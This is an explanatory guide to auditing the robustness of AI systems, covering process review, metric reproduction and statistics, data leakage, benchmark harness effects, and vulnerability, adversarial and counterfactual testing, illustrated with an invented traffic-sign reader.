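# Testing the robustness of AI systems: process review, metrics evaluation, vulnerability testing, adversarial testing and counterfactual testing

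## What is an AI robustness audit, and what are its five methods?

An AI robustness audit is a structured assessment of whether the evidence supports a claim that an AI system will keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Some changes occur naturally, such as fog in front of a camera, and others come from people trying to make the system fail. Organisations use their own staff or hire outside firms to carry out audits, and the case for an audit is strongest where mistakes can hurt people, for example in medicine, transport or lending. The five main methods are process review, metrics evaluation, vulnerability testing, adversarial testing and counterfactual testing.

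### Robustness and accuracy

The usual way to judge a machine-learning model is to train it on part of the collected data and measure how often it is right on the rest, which gives its accuracy on ordinary test data. In an invented example, an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, correctly identifies 97% of traffic signs in clear photographs and 61% in fog. The test photographs came from the same sunny streets as the training photographs, so the 97% figure is a sound measure of accuracy in clear conditions but not in fog.

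A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was developed on and the data it receives in use. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe a shift from signs photographed in an area where it rarely snows to the same signs in severe snow. Shifts can also happen gradually, as social habits or the economy change. Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that good accuracy on ordinary data is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. A model that misreads signs in sunshine will most likely misread them in snow too, but one that reads them well in sunshine may still misread them in snow.

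The two ideas also come apart in the mathematics. *Towards algorithm auditing*, an article on the auditing of machine-learning systems, expresses accuracy as an expected loss and robustness against attack as an expected worst-case loss:

expected loss = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

adversarial risk = E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(y, f(x + δ)) ]

Here f is the model, x an input, y the right answer, L a penalty for a wrong output, and E an average over the data. In the second line, δ is a change to the input and Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes. The second line takes the highest loss that any change in the set can cause for each input, then averages those losses. The two lines give the same number if the set contains only "no change", and adding changes to the set can raise the second number but never lower it. A model's worst-case loss therefore depends on the choice of Δ(x).

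Researchers separate adversarial from non-adversarial robustness because they call for different measures. An opponent will look for the most damaging change, so it makes sense to measure the worst case. For a natural condition such as fog, the average result over many foggy pictures is usually more informative. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025) mentions a real failure of each kind in Tesla cars. The Full Self-Driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, which is a non-adversarial failure, and stickers on the ground fooled Autopilot, which is an adversarial one.

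### Robustness of what, to what, to what standard

Tocchetti and colleagues surveyed several hundred papers and concluded that robustness is ill-defined because different branches of machine learning approach it from different viewpoints. The general definition they report concerns a model's insensitivity to errors in its own parameters (the numbers it learns in training), rather than to changes in its inputs, such as fog in an image. Ben Braiek and Khomh also find the everyday definition, stable performance under changing inputs, vague because it doesn't specify which changes count or how stable performance must be. They propose calling a model robust if changes within a stated range do not push its performance below a stated tolerance.

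Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, apply the idea to the whole system around the model, and theirs is the definition to keep in mind. Robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep its specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. A sentence that fills in the blanks of that definition is a robustness claim. For the sign reader it might run:

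> Version 4.1 of the sign reader, running on the camera unit it ships with, will correctly identify the sign in at least 90 per cent of test images with simulated fog of severity 3 on a five-step scale.

The system is version 4.1 together with its camera unit, so a result for version 4.0, or for the classifier alone on a laboratory computer, is not enough to decide whether the claim holds. Failures can arise between components. For example, a camera unit that compresses dim images heavily can ruin a picture before the classifier receives it. The behaviour is naming the correct sign, and the condition is simulated fog of a stated severity. The acceptance criterion, which is the result a test must reach to support the claim, is 90 per cent.

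Owotogbe and colleagues list other forms of criteria, including a maximum permitted change in the output and a maximum probability of error. How strict a criterion should be depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that a tool for clinical decisions leaves much less room for lost performance than a spam filter does. Test results can't determine a threshold such as the 90, so somebody has to choose it, preferably before seeing the results, because a criterion chosen afterwards is likely to fall just below whatever the system achieved.

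The claim is also narrow, since it covers only simulated fog and leaves out fog of severity 4, snow, dusk and dirt on the lens. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to the others. An auditor cannot check a brochure's promise of "robust performance in all weathers" as it stands. The auditor has to break it into several claims like the one above, or decline to reach a conclusion.

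### Tests and audits

Suppose the developer runs the fog test on 1,000 images and the system names 914 signs correctly. This test result is an observation about one version of the system on one set of images. A developer in a hurry might stop at this result because 91.4% is above 90%.

An auditor still has to judge whether the observation supports the claim, because the 91.4 per cent figure alone doesn't reveal weaknesses in the test. A random sample of 1,000 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be a little under 90 per cent. Some of the pictures may have been in the training data. The simulated fog may be uniform, whereas real fog thickens with distance. The developer may have tested version 4.0, or tried six sets of foggy images and reported only the best result.

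*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes a software standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, which defines an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" of products and processes to regulations, standards, plans and the like. In a robustness audit, the auditor judges the system against the claim and its acceptance criterion. The evidence can include logs, monitoring outputs, data and development records as well as test results. The auditor has to state the judgement, its scope and its limits, and may well conclude that the evidence is insufficient to decide either way. That would be a fair verdict for the sign reader, given its 1,000 pictures and its margin of error, even if every other doubt turned out to be groundless.

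### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and the intermediate values it computes to produce an output. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as code, documents, data and the developer's internal test results. *Access Denied* (2025) also lists grey-box access, a partial view of the model's inner workings.

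*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and white-box access, which includes the model's parameters, to crash-testing the car and inspecting every component. A white-box auditor can therefore do everything a black-box auditor can. The paper also notes that even a complete view of the trained model does not reveal the developers' process and reasoning. Outside-the-box access, which covers this kind of information, is therefore a separate kind of access, and an auditor may have all the documents but no way to query the model. *Algorithm Auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and Treleaven, 2022) places an auditor who sees only the development process on the lowest of its seven levels of access.

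Raji and colleagues observe that outside auditors see only a system's outputs, because companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. A company's own auditors see much more, but they report mainly to their employer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) argues that nobody can properly interpret an audit unless the auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used. If auditors report that they found no way to make the sign reader fail, that is weak evidence if they could only send it pictures for an afternoon, and a good deal stronger if they had its parameters and used them to search for failures.

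### The five methods

This is a working division, and no published standard or framework appears to use exactly these five methods. Each method addresses a different doubt about the claim.

In a process review, the auditor examines whether the developer built, tested, changed and monitored the system soundly, by reading records and code and interviewing staff. For the sign reader, the auditor would check where the photographs came from, whether any of them showed fog, and who approved the change from version 4.0 to 4.1. The method requires outside-the-box access. It can reveal that nobody tested the system in fog, but not how the system behaves in fog.

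Metrics evaluation checks whether the reported measures are correct, reproducible and suited to the robustness claim. The auditor would recompute the 91.4 from the raw outputs and then consider whether the overall share of correct signs is the right measure. A system could score 91.4 while misreading a third of the stop signs if stop signs are rare in the test set. Process review and metrics evaluation can find the same fault through different evidence. If the team tested on six sets of images and reported only the best result, a process reviewer may find six entries in the log, and a metrics evaluator may find that the score drops on new images.

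Vulnerability testing is a systematic search for known kinds of weakness in the model and the system around it. The auditor works through a catalogue (glare, motion blur, stickers, tampered training data, an unprotected update channel in the camera unit) and lists the entries that apply to the sign reader.

In adversarial testing, the auditor acts as an attacker who chooses inputs to make the system fail and adapts after each failed attempt, and measures how often the system fails. This requires a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker's aims, knowledge, access and resources. For the sign reader, the threat model might allow the attacker to cover at most a tenth of a sign with stickers and to try 500 designs. The measured failure rate applies under those assumptions, and would probably be higher if the attacker could cover more of the sign or try more designs.

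Counterfactual testing checks whether a system's output depends on the right things. The auditor changes one meaningful feature of an input, holds the rest fixed, and compares the response with the one expected. For example, changing the 30 on a speed-limit sign to an 80 should change a classifier's answer, but moving the original sign from a village street to a motorway should not. If the move does change the answer, the classifier is relying on the road as well as the sign. A counterfactual tester chooses the edit beforehand for its meaning, whereas an adversarial tester will take any edit that breaks the system, however meaningless, and usually keeps to edits that leave the right answer unchanged.

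The fog test can fall under more than one method. If the developer has already run it, checking the result is part of metrics evaluation. If nobody has, the auditor will probably run it as part of vulnerability testing, since trouble with bad weather is a well-known weakness of image classifiers. This overlap is a flaw in the classification, but it does no harm as long as somebody runs the test.

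### How other authors draw the lines

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes three audit tasks: validating the model's design, testing its robustness within the system, and testing whether the defences are sound. *Holistic AI*, an auditing firm's case study on the UK government's website, lists only two topics under robustness, dataset shifts and adversarial threats. Koshiyama and colleagues include accuracy among their four criteria for rating robustness, so sources don't agree even on the boundary between the two.

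Practitioners notice the lack of a settled scheme. For the thesis *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, Sewandono (2023) interviewed AI auditors at an accountancy firm in the Netherlands. The auditors took their questions from a range of frameworks and had trouble combining them and working out which were relevant. Sewandono's literature search found fourteen frameworks.

For robustness, the most troublesome overlap is between vulnerability testing and adversarial testing. Raji and colleagues describe adversarial testing as a way of finding vulnerabilities. The Australian government's testing criteria, in *Statement 28*, likewise recommend it to agencies as an attempt to break security and privacy measures "to identify weaknesses". This usage is reasonable, since a serious attack tends to find weaknesses, but it merges two results that support different conclusions. Here, vulnerability testing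 means listing a system's weaknesses, and adversarial testing means measuring how well the system resists attack.

Vulnerability testing and adversarial testing can use the same sticker. A vulnerability tester who fools the sign reader with it adds to the inventory that the system misreads signs with stickers on them. An adversarial tester also varies the sticker's size, position and pattern, and reports that the system still reads, say, 58 per cent of signs correctly when an opponent may cover a tenth of the surface. An engineer can start repairs from the inventory, but an auditor needs the percentage to check whether the system meets an acceptance criterion of 90 per cent against such an opponent.

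## What can a review of the development process show?

Before a developer reports a test score, its staff decide what the system is for, which data to collect, which model to keep and when to stop testing. A process review usually begins with a request for the documents that record those decisions. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), written for the European Data Protection Board's pool of experts, gives a long list of questions to ask when reading them. The checklist is mainly about bias and data-protection law, but its questions on versions, data and testing apply equally well to a robustness audit.

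### What to ask for

The auditor starts with the requirements specification, which should state what the system is for, the conditions in which it will operate, and the conditions in which nobody should rely on it. Suppose the specification requires the sign reader to work in visibility as low as 50 metres, but the thickest fog in the tests only reduced visibility to 200 metres. The developer has never tested the system at its stated limit. Some specifications contain no limits, so the auditor has nothing to compare the tests against.

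The auditor next reviews the records of where the data came from and how the developer divided it. These usually include a datasheet, which describes how people collected the dataset and what it contains. The auditor should also ask for the script that split the images into training and test sets. The auditor may find from the datasheet that the collection has no photographs of fog, or from the script that near-identical photographs went into both sets.

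To check how a model was selected, a reviewer can request the experiment log. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, a checklist from Singapore, has developers record the settings and performance of the other models they tried and how they arrived at the final one. Without such a log, a reviewer can mistake a lucky model for a good one. Suppose a team trains 40 models, each of which would read 89% of foggy signs correctly in the long run, and scores them all on 1,000 images. If the models' errors are independent, the best score will be about 91% on average. If the team reports only that score, the model will probably pass a 90% threshold even though its long-run accuracy is 89%. The effect is smaller, but still present, if the models tend to fail on the same images.

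The test plan should be dated and signed. The date shows whether the acceptance criterion was set before the results were known. The signature shows whether developers approved their own tests, which would give them a reason to make the tests easy to pass. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, recommends assessors who were not front-line developers of the system. Galdon Clavell also asks whether the plan includes boundary values and extreme cases, which a hurried team is likely to leave out.

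Test results apply only to the version that the developer tested, so the auditor also needs the change log. A new model, image library or camera driver can alter the system's behaviour. Under the Australian government's *Statement 27*, testers check that a system records relevant changes along with the time, the system version and the person responsible. The auditor lists every change made since the last robustness test. If a camera update began compressing images more heavily two weeks after the fog test, the 91.4% was measured on a system that is no longer on the road.

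The remaining documents are the monitoring plan, the fallback procedure and the incident register. After release, the inputs may drift away from the test data, and these documents show whether anyone would notice a failure and what would happen next. Often the defect is that something is missing, such as a person on duty to receive an alarm or a trial of the fallback. An empty incident register is hard to interpret, but if a sign-recognition system has been running on thousands of cars for a year, it probably means that drivers have no way to report misread signs.

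### Tracing one release

A document records what somebody wrote down, which may differ from what happened. To test the documents, the auditor picks one released version and follows it backwards. The auditor should make the choice, since the developer would naturally offer its best-documented release. For version 4.1 of the sign reader, the trace might go like this:

1. Copy the software from a camera in an actual car and compute its hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Compare it with the hash of the package that the developer approved for release.
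2. Find the exact code, libraries and training settings that produced the package.
3. Retrieve the training data as they stood on the day of training, and compare the files with those in the test set.
4. Find the raw output for each test image, recompute the score, and run the released version on the test set again.

The trace depends on records that the developer kept at the time. Galdon Clavell asks whether a digital signature covers the entire package, which would settle the first step. AI Verify has a check for linking each model version to its code, parameters and source data, and another for logging when and how the developer deployed it. A gap at any step is a finding. For example, if reviewers cannot retrieve the training data, they cannot rule out an overlap with the test images. Small random differences in computation may explain why a new run gives 91.2% instead of 91.4%, but they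 are unlikely to explain a drop to 84%.

Raji and colleagues take the idea of traceability from aerospace, where engineers record how each requirement relates to its source and to the design. They warn that traceability is harder in AI, because the origin of a large dataset is often unclear and the numbers inside a model are difficult to interpret. A successful trace of version 4.1 would show which data and code produced the model, but not why it reads signs as it does.

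Logs help check dates. If the approval form for the test plan is dated 3 March but the server log shows the fog test running on 20 February, the approval came after the results. In interviews, the auditor can ask several people separately the same question, such as how the team chose the foggy images, and follow up on any differences. Raji and colleagues recommend interviews partly because decisions that are reasonable on their own can combine into a failure. For example, the camera team may have increased compression to save bandwidth while the classifier team assumed it would stay the same, and neither team's documents would contain a mistake.

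### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available in use, or when its training and test data overlap. Unlike most defects, which lower a test score, leakage usually raises it, so a developer who sees a good score has little reason to check for leakage.

Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 foggy test images show signs that also appear in the training set, photographed from a few metres further away. The sign reader gets 297 of those right and 617 of the other 700, so the developer reports 91.4% accuracy and a pass. On signs that are not in the training set, the system is right only 88.1% of the time, which is below the threshold. The auditor could not detect the overlap from the total score, but could find it by comparing the training and test files.

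Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Four of them come from a failure to keep training and test data apart:

- The researchers have no separate test set.
- The same items appear in both sets.
- The researchers prepare both sets together, for example by filling in missing values from the whole dataset.
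- The researchers choose the model's input variables by looking at both sets.

A fifth type is an input that the model should not have. In one study, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In the other three types, the test set does not represent the cases the claim covers. The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out the difficult cases, as when a study of autism excluded borderline diagnoses. This is a particular danger for robustness claims because they are always about stated conditions.

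To find out how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers that had exposed errors in published machine-learning research. They found 22, covering 17 scientific fields and 294 affected studies, and all 22 reported leakage. Other counts circulate because the list has changed over time. Their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gave 20 papers, 17 fields and 329 affected studies. By May 2024, their running list, on the Princeton University page of the same name, had reached 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The drop from 329 to 294 is probably due to a recount, since the preprint counted all 62 studies in one radiology review as affected and the running list counts only 16.

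None of these figures is a rate, because nobody drew a random sample of studies. Kapoor and Narayanan present theirs as a lower bound, and point out that most reviewers read only a study's text, not its code. According to *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, researchers who search a field systematically often find leakage in the majority of the studies they sample. The survey covers academic research, though. Commercial developers can try a model on a small scale in real use to see whether its score holds up, which many scientists can't do. An auditor should ask for the results of any such trial.

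Kapoor and Narayanan also examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and all four contained leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models had no advantage in three of the papers. In the fourth, the advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 on a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. All four papers had appeared in leading political science journals. Nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers alone, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to go through the code and rerun the analysis, much as an auditor does when tracing a release.

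In "Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science", Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", with 21 questions that make them argue why their results are free of leakage. They concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code, the data and the computing environment. An auditor who receives only the completed sheet therefore can't verify them.

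### Raji and colleagues' framework

Raji and colleagues' SMACTR framework combines process review with testing in five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They designed it for internal auditors who judge a product against their company's ethical principles, but auditors can use a robustness claim instead. In the running example, a consultancy builds and audits a smile detector for an imaginary company, Happy-Go-Lucky, which wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

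In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product requirements, review the intended use and consider who might be harmed. They barely interact with the system. For the photo booth, the likely harms are inconvenience and the exclusion of some customers.

In the mapping stage, they work out who built which part, draw up an overview of the system, read the existing development records and interview staff. They also begin a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard method in safety engineering. An FMEA lists how each part of a system could fail, how bad the result would be and how often it is likely to happen. The smile detector could fail for autistic people, whose expressions may differ from those it has learned, and for customers from cultures where people smile less in formal photographs. An invented FMEA for the sign reader might begin as follows:

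| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens | Dirt covers part of the view | System misses a sign | Medium | High |
| Image compression | Fine detail disappears in dim light | System reads 30 as 80 | High | Medium |
| Classifier | A sticker changes the answer | System misses a stop sign | High | Low |
| Update channel | Some cameras stay on version 4.0 | Test results don't apply to those cameras | Medium | Low |

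In artifact collection, auditors look for the documents that development should have produced. These include datasheets and model cards, which summarise a model's intended use and measured performance. For the smile detector, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the dataset belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or have the product team do so. This helps the next audit, but a datasheet written two years late records only what people remember.

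In the testing stage, the auditors choose tests according to the priorities in the FMEA. For the sign reader, they would probably start with compression in dim light. For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues suggest using examples altered to confuse the model, and in their story the tests show that it works less well for some under-represented groups. The auditors then update the FMEA. If stickers fooled the sign reader in four attempts out of ten, a likelihood rating of "low" would no longer be sensible. That rating was doubtful even before the test, because an attacker who finds a sticker that works can use it as often as they like.

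In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the expectations set during scoping, agree on fixes with the engineers and assemble the records into a file that others can follow. For the photo booth, the fixes might include retraining on more varied faces and leaving the smile trigger off until the customer switches it on.

An FMEA covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Raji and colleagues acknowledge a similar criticism of risk-based governance more generally, which failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis. The photo booth example is hypothetical, so it shows how the stages fit together but not whether such audits catch more faults. On that question, Raji and colleagues rely on an analogy with industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where auditable processes have accompanied large improvements in safety.

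### AI Verify

Singapore's AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, runs it. The authority launched the first version in 2022, and the current one, from 29 May 2025, also covers generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists 106 checks under 11 principles, including ten checks for robustness and ten for reproducibility, and maps the framework to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI.

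Each check consists of a desired outcome, a process for reaching it and evidence that the company followed the process. In one reproducibility check, the outcome is a record of where the model came from, the process is version control, and the evidence is documents that link each model version to its code, settings and data. The company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

The technical tests run in separate software. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* explains that a company can run them from a command line or a web portal and use the results across its reports. The report templates specify which tests and process checks a report needs. For applications built on large language models, the foundation offers another toolkit, Project Moonshot. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) describes a pilot the foundation began in February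 2025, which paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

The pairing lets a reader compare a company's account of its testing with actual results. The process checks are weaker evidence when a company completes them itself. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists because they encourage box-ticking, and suggest asking engineers to describe what they do instead. AI Verify's space for an explanation partly addresses this problem, but an auditor should still treat each "Yes" as a claim and trace a sample of them back to supporting evidence.

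### Good paperwork and fragile systems

One objection to process review is that a developer can keep excellent records and still build a system that fails in fog. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Companies that expect an audit learn which documents auditors look for, and they can produce more of them without changing the product. Aerospace has some of the most thorough records of any industry. Raji and colleagues hold it up as a model, but they also cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning that safety work is never finished.

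Good records alone can't establish how a system behaves. Gaps in the records don't reliably indicate a lack of robustness either. Verma and colleagues report that many AI developers regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, so gaps are common and a robust system may well have them. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a failure to reproduce a research result means the evidence for the claim is insufficient, but the claim may still be true.

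A review of the development process can reveal some faults that are invisible in the finished system. A tester who receives version 4.1 of a sign-recognition system can measure how well it reads signs in fog, but can't discover from the software that the developer changed the acceptance criterion from 95% after the results came in, that nobody answers the alarms, or that the developer plans to release version 4.2 without a fog test.

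Leakage is a less clear-cut case, because a test on new data can expose an inflated score. A process review also reveals the cause and which other scores came from the same faulty split. Sometimes new data are slow to arrive. In one of the civil-war papers that Kapoor and Narayanan examined, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Testing such a model on new cases might mean waiting years, whereas reviewers can inspect the code now.

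## Do the reported metrics show that the system is robust?

Metrics evaluation starts with a number the developer reported, such as the sign reader's 91.4% in fog. The auditor tries to reproduce the number, works out how much chance could have affected it, and considers whether it measures the property in the robustness claim. A number can pass two of these checks and fail the third. If somebody had mistakenly labelled 50,000 clear photographs as "fog", the score on them would be reproducible and very precise, but it would not measure how well the system reads signs in fog.

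### Reproducing the number

The auditor needs the raw outputs, the test images, the scoring code and the settings of the test run. Recomputing the score from the raw outputs catches scoring mistakes. Suppose the sign reader gave no answer for 40 of 1,000 foggy images, and the developer left those 40 out. If the system read 877 of the other 960 correctly, the developer would report 91.4%, but the system read only 87.7% of all 1,000 images correctly.

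Recomputing won't show whether the test ran the system the way customers do. For that, the auditor has to examine the harness, the software that feeds test items to a model and collects its answers. A recent case from capability testing shows how much a harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks with a scoring method) made up of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games.

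The scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers, but that explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, the scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness. Effort affected scores far more on the Standard harness, where they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, than on the Provider Adapter harness, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

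OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the cause in July. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game from scratch. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra later showed a gap in the same direction.

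OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings customers use, while ARC Prize wants a shared, minimal interface so that it can compare companies fairly. Both aims are sensible, but they require different harnesses, and scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%.

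These capability scores don't measure how Astra performs under changed conditions, but robustness scores depend on the harness in the same way. Suppose an auditor tests whether a chatbot still obeys an instruction after 200 messages. If the harness drops old messages, the chatbot will lose the instruction, and the auditor may record a weakness that the real product doesn't have. A harness can also hide a real weakness. For example, feeding the sign reader uncompressed pictures would hide the damage that the camera unit does to dim images. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, advises developers to test on hardware with the same memory, speed and numerical accuracy as the final system.

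### How much of the number could be chance

The sign reader's 1,000 foggy images were too few to rule out a true accuracy below 90%. The developer would need about 1,550 images if the measured accuracy stayed at 91.4%. This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the images are a random sample of the conditions in the claim, and if they aren't, adding more images of the same kind wouldn't help.

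A test with no failures at all needs a different calculation. Suppose the sign reader reads 300 stop signs in clear weather without a mistake. If p is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. With no failures in 300 trials, the auditor can say at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. That still allows one misread stop sign in every hundred. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

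Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If the 300 images are ten video frames each of 30 signs, a system that reads one frame of a sign correctly will probably read the other nine correctly too. In the worst case, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 10%. Similarly, running a language model ten times on each of 100 questions produces 1,000 outputs but still tests only 100 questions. The repeats help to measure how much the model's answers vary from run to run.

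Few benchmark developers do these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An auditor who wants a margin of error will often have to calculate it from the raw outputs.

### Which measure fits the claim

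Most measures of robustness to natural changes start from accuracy under perturbation, where a perturbation is a defined change to an input, such as added noise. If A_c is accuracy on clean inputs and A_p is accuracy on perturbed ones, then:

A_p = correct answers on perturbed inputs / number of perturbed inputs

absolute drop = A_c − A_p

relative drop = (A_c − A_p) / A_c

These measures can rank the same two models differently. In an invented case, noise reduces model A's accuracy from 95% to 80% and model B's from 85% to 78%:

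| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean inputs | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy under noise | 80% | 78% |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 7 points |
| Relative drop | 15.8% | 8.2% |

Model B has the smaller drop, but model A is still more accurate under noise, so a developer can truthfully report whichever metric favors the model they want to sell. *RobustFormer* (2024), a paper on image and video models, subtracts each kind of drop from 1 to get a robustness score. With the absolute drop, A would score 0.85 and B 0.93, and somebody who saw only those scores would choose B, even though it makes more mistakes under noise.

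The same conflict arises with the standard measures for ImageNet-C, a well-known collection of photographs to which researchers added 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so, as *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains, researchers divide a model's errors on each one by a baseline model's errors. *DFM-X* (2023) gives two versions. Mean corruption error divides the total errors, and relative corruption error divides the increases in error from clean to corrupted images. In both, a value below 1 means that the model is more robust than the baseline. With B as the baseline and a single kind of noise, A's results are:

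corruption error = 20 / 22 = 0.91

relative corruption error = (20 − 5) / (22 − 15) = 2.14

Model A is therefore more robust than B on one measure and much less robust on the other. This has happened with real models. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ResNet appeared less robust on the relative measure than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier.

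The choice of measure should depend on the wording of the robustness claim. Only A meets a claim of at least 79% accuracy under this noise, while only B meets a claim that accuracy drops by no more than 10 points. A minimum accuracy is more useful to most users, because a driver in fog needs the system to read the sign correctly, and a small drop may only mean that it reads signs poorly in sunshine too. Drops are still informative when conditions may become worse than those in the test. If doubling the noise doubled each model's drop, A would fall to 65% accuracy and B only to 71%. Drops may not grow in proportion to the noise, but a steep drop is a good reason to test under more severe conditions.

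Chance also affects the ranking. If the developer tested A and B on separate samples of 1,000 noisy images each, the difference between 80% and 78% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it would not show which model is better. Testing both models on the same images is more informative, because the auditor can count the images on which the models disagree. Suppose A alone is right on 50 images and B alone is right on 30. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

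To catch failures that an average conceals, such as misread stop signs, an auditor can use worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group that the auditor defines:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of A_g

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 foggy images show stop signs, and the sign reader gets 40 of those and 874 of the other 940 right. The overall score is still 91.4%, but worst-group accuracy is 67%. With only 60 stop signs, the margin of error is about 12 points, so the auditor should ask for more images of stop signs before relying heavily on the 67% figure.

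Worst-group accuracy is also biased downwards, because the worst group usually scores lowest partly by chance. Suppose the sign reader is right 91% of the time on each of 40 types of sign, and the test has 25 images of each type. There is a better than even chance that its measured accuracy on at least one type will be 76% or less. The auditor can deal with this by choosing the important groups before the test or by testing the worst group again on new images.

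Many systems also report how confident they are in each answer, and other parts of the system may rely on that figure. A car might warn the driver when the sign reader's confidence falls below 80%. Calibration error measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The auditor sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates:

calibration error = Σ over bins b of (n_b / n) × |A_b − C_b|

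Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, and A_b and C_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose 700 answers in fog have an average confidence of 98% and are right 96% of the time, while the other 300 have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80.7% of the time. The calibration error is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9.3, or about 4.2 percentage points. The auditor should compare this with the figure for clear weather. If fog makes the system less accurate but no less confident, the car won't warn the driver when a warning is most useful.

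Against an opponent, auditors use other measures, robust accuracy and attack success rate, which belong to adversarial testing.

### Five families of measure in a draft standard

ISO, the international standards body, is preparing a standard on statistical tests of robustness for neural networks, the type of model behind most image and language systems. The draft dated 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), describes five families of measures. It was open for comment, so the details may change.

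| Family | What the tester measures | How the tester uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Loss of performance between expected and unexpected conditions | Passes the system if the drop is below a limit |
| Targeted perturbation | Share of cases that fail a specific test, such as adding a typo | Passes the system if the failure rate is below a limit |
| Separability | Estimate of the smallest change that could alter a decision | Compares models |
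| Reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the system breaks a robustness requirement | Passes the system if the probability is below a limit |
| Curvature | How sharply the surface formed by the model's outputs bends | Compares models |

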